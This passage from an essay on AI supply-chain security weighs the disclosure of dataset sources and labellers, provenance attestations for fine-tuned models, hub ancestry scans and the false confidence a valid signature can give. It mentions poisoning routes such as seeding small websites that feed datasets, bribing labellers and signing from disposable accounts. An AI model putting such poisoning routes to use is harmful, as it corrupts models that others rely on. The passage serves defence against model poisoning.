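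Detailed records could also help attackers. A public list of sources shows which small websites will probably feed the next version of a dataset, and a public list of labellers identifies people an attacker could bribe. Souly and colleagues argue that openness about poisoning favours defenders, since the attacker has to choose the poisoned samples first and the defender can inspect the data and the model afterwards. But they were defending the publication of their research, and the argument is weaker for source lists, because a dataset that collects from the same websites every year gives the attacker another chance. Publishers can limit the risk by releasing the source list only after they finish collecting, and by replacing labellers' names with codes. An attacker learns nothing new from a source list if the dataset is already a public list of links.

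Requiring attestations would burden small publishers more than large ones. A student who uploads a fine-tuned model has no compliance department, and companies that accepted only fully documented models would end up using those from a few large firms. But the few facts that matter most for a student's model are the digests of the base model and the data, the training settings and a way to contact the publisher. Training software could record most of these automatically, and a hub could sign them at upload.

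Hubs could also check ancestry. A hundred machines could scan the 2.9 million repositories that Hugging Face hosted in July 2026 in about six weeks, at two minutes per repository. However, the tool by Bin Adil and Aamir can't yet read every file format. Buyers can also ask for less when the risk is low, as the complaints company did when it accepted the unsigned letters for testing only.

The most serious risk is false confidence. If a manager sees "signature valid" and cancels the trial, the company is worse off than it would have been with no signature. To reduce this risk, an approval screen could show "signed by Fennick Labs; training data not independently checked" instead of a green tick. The company could also require the trial whatever the attestation contains, as rule 8 of its policy does. Having to sign may make an honest publisher more careful, but not an attacker who plans to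 abandon a newly opened account.
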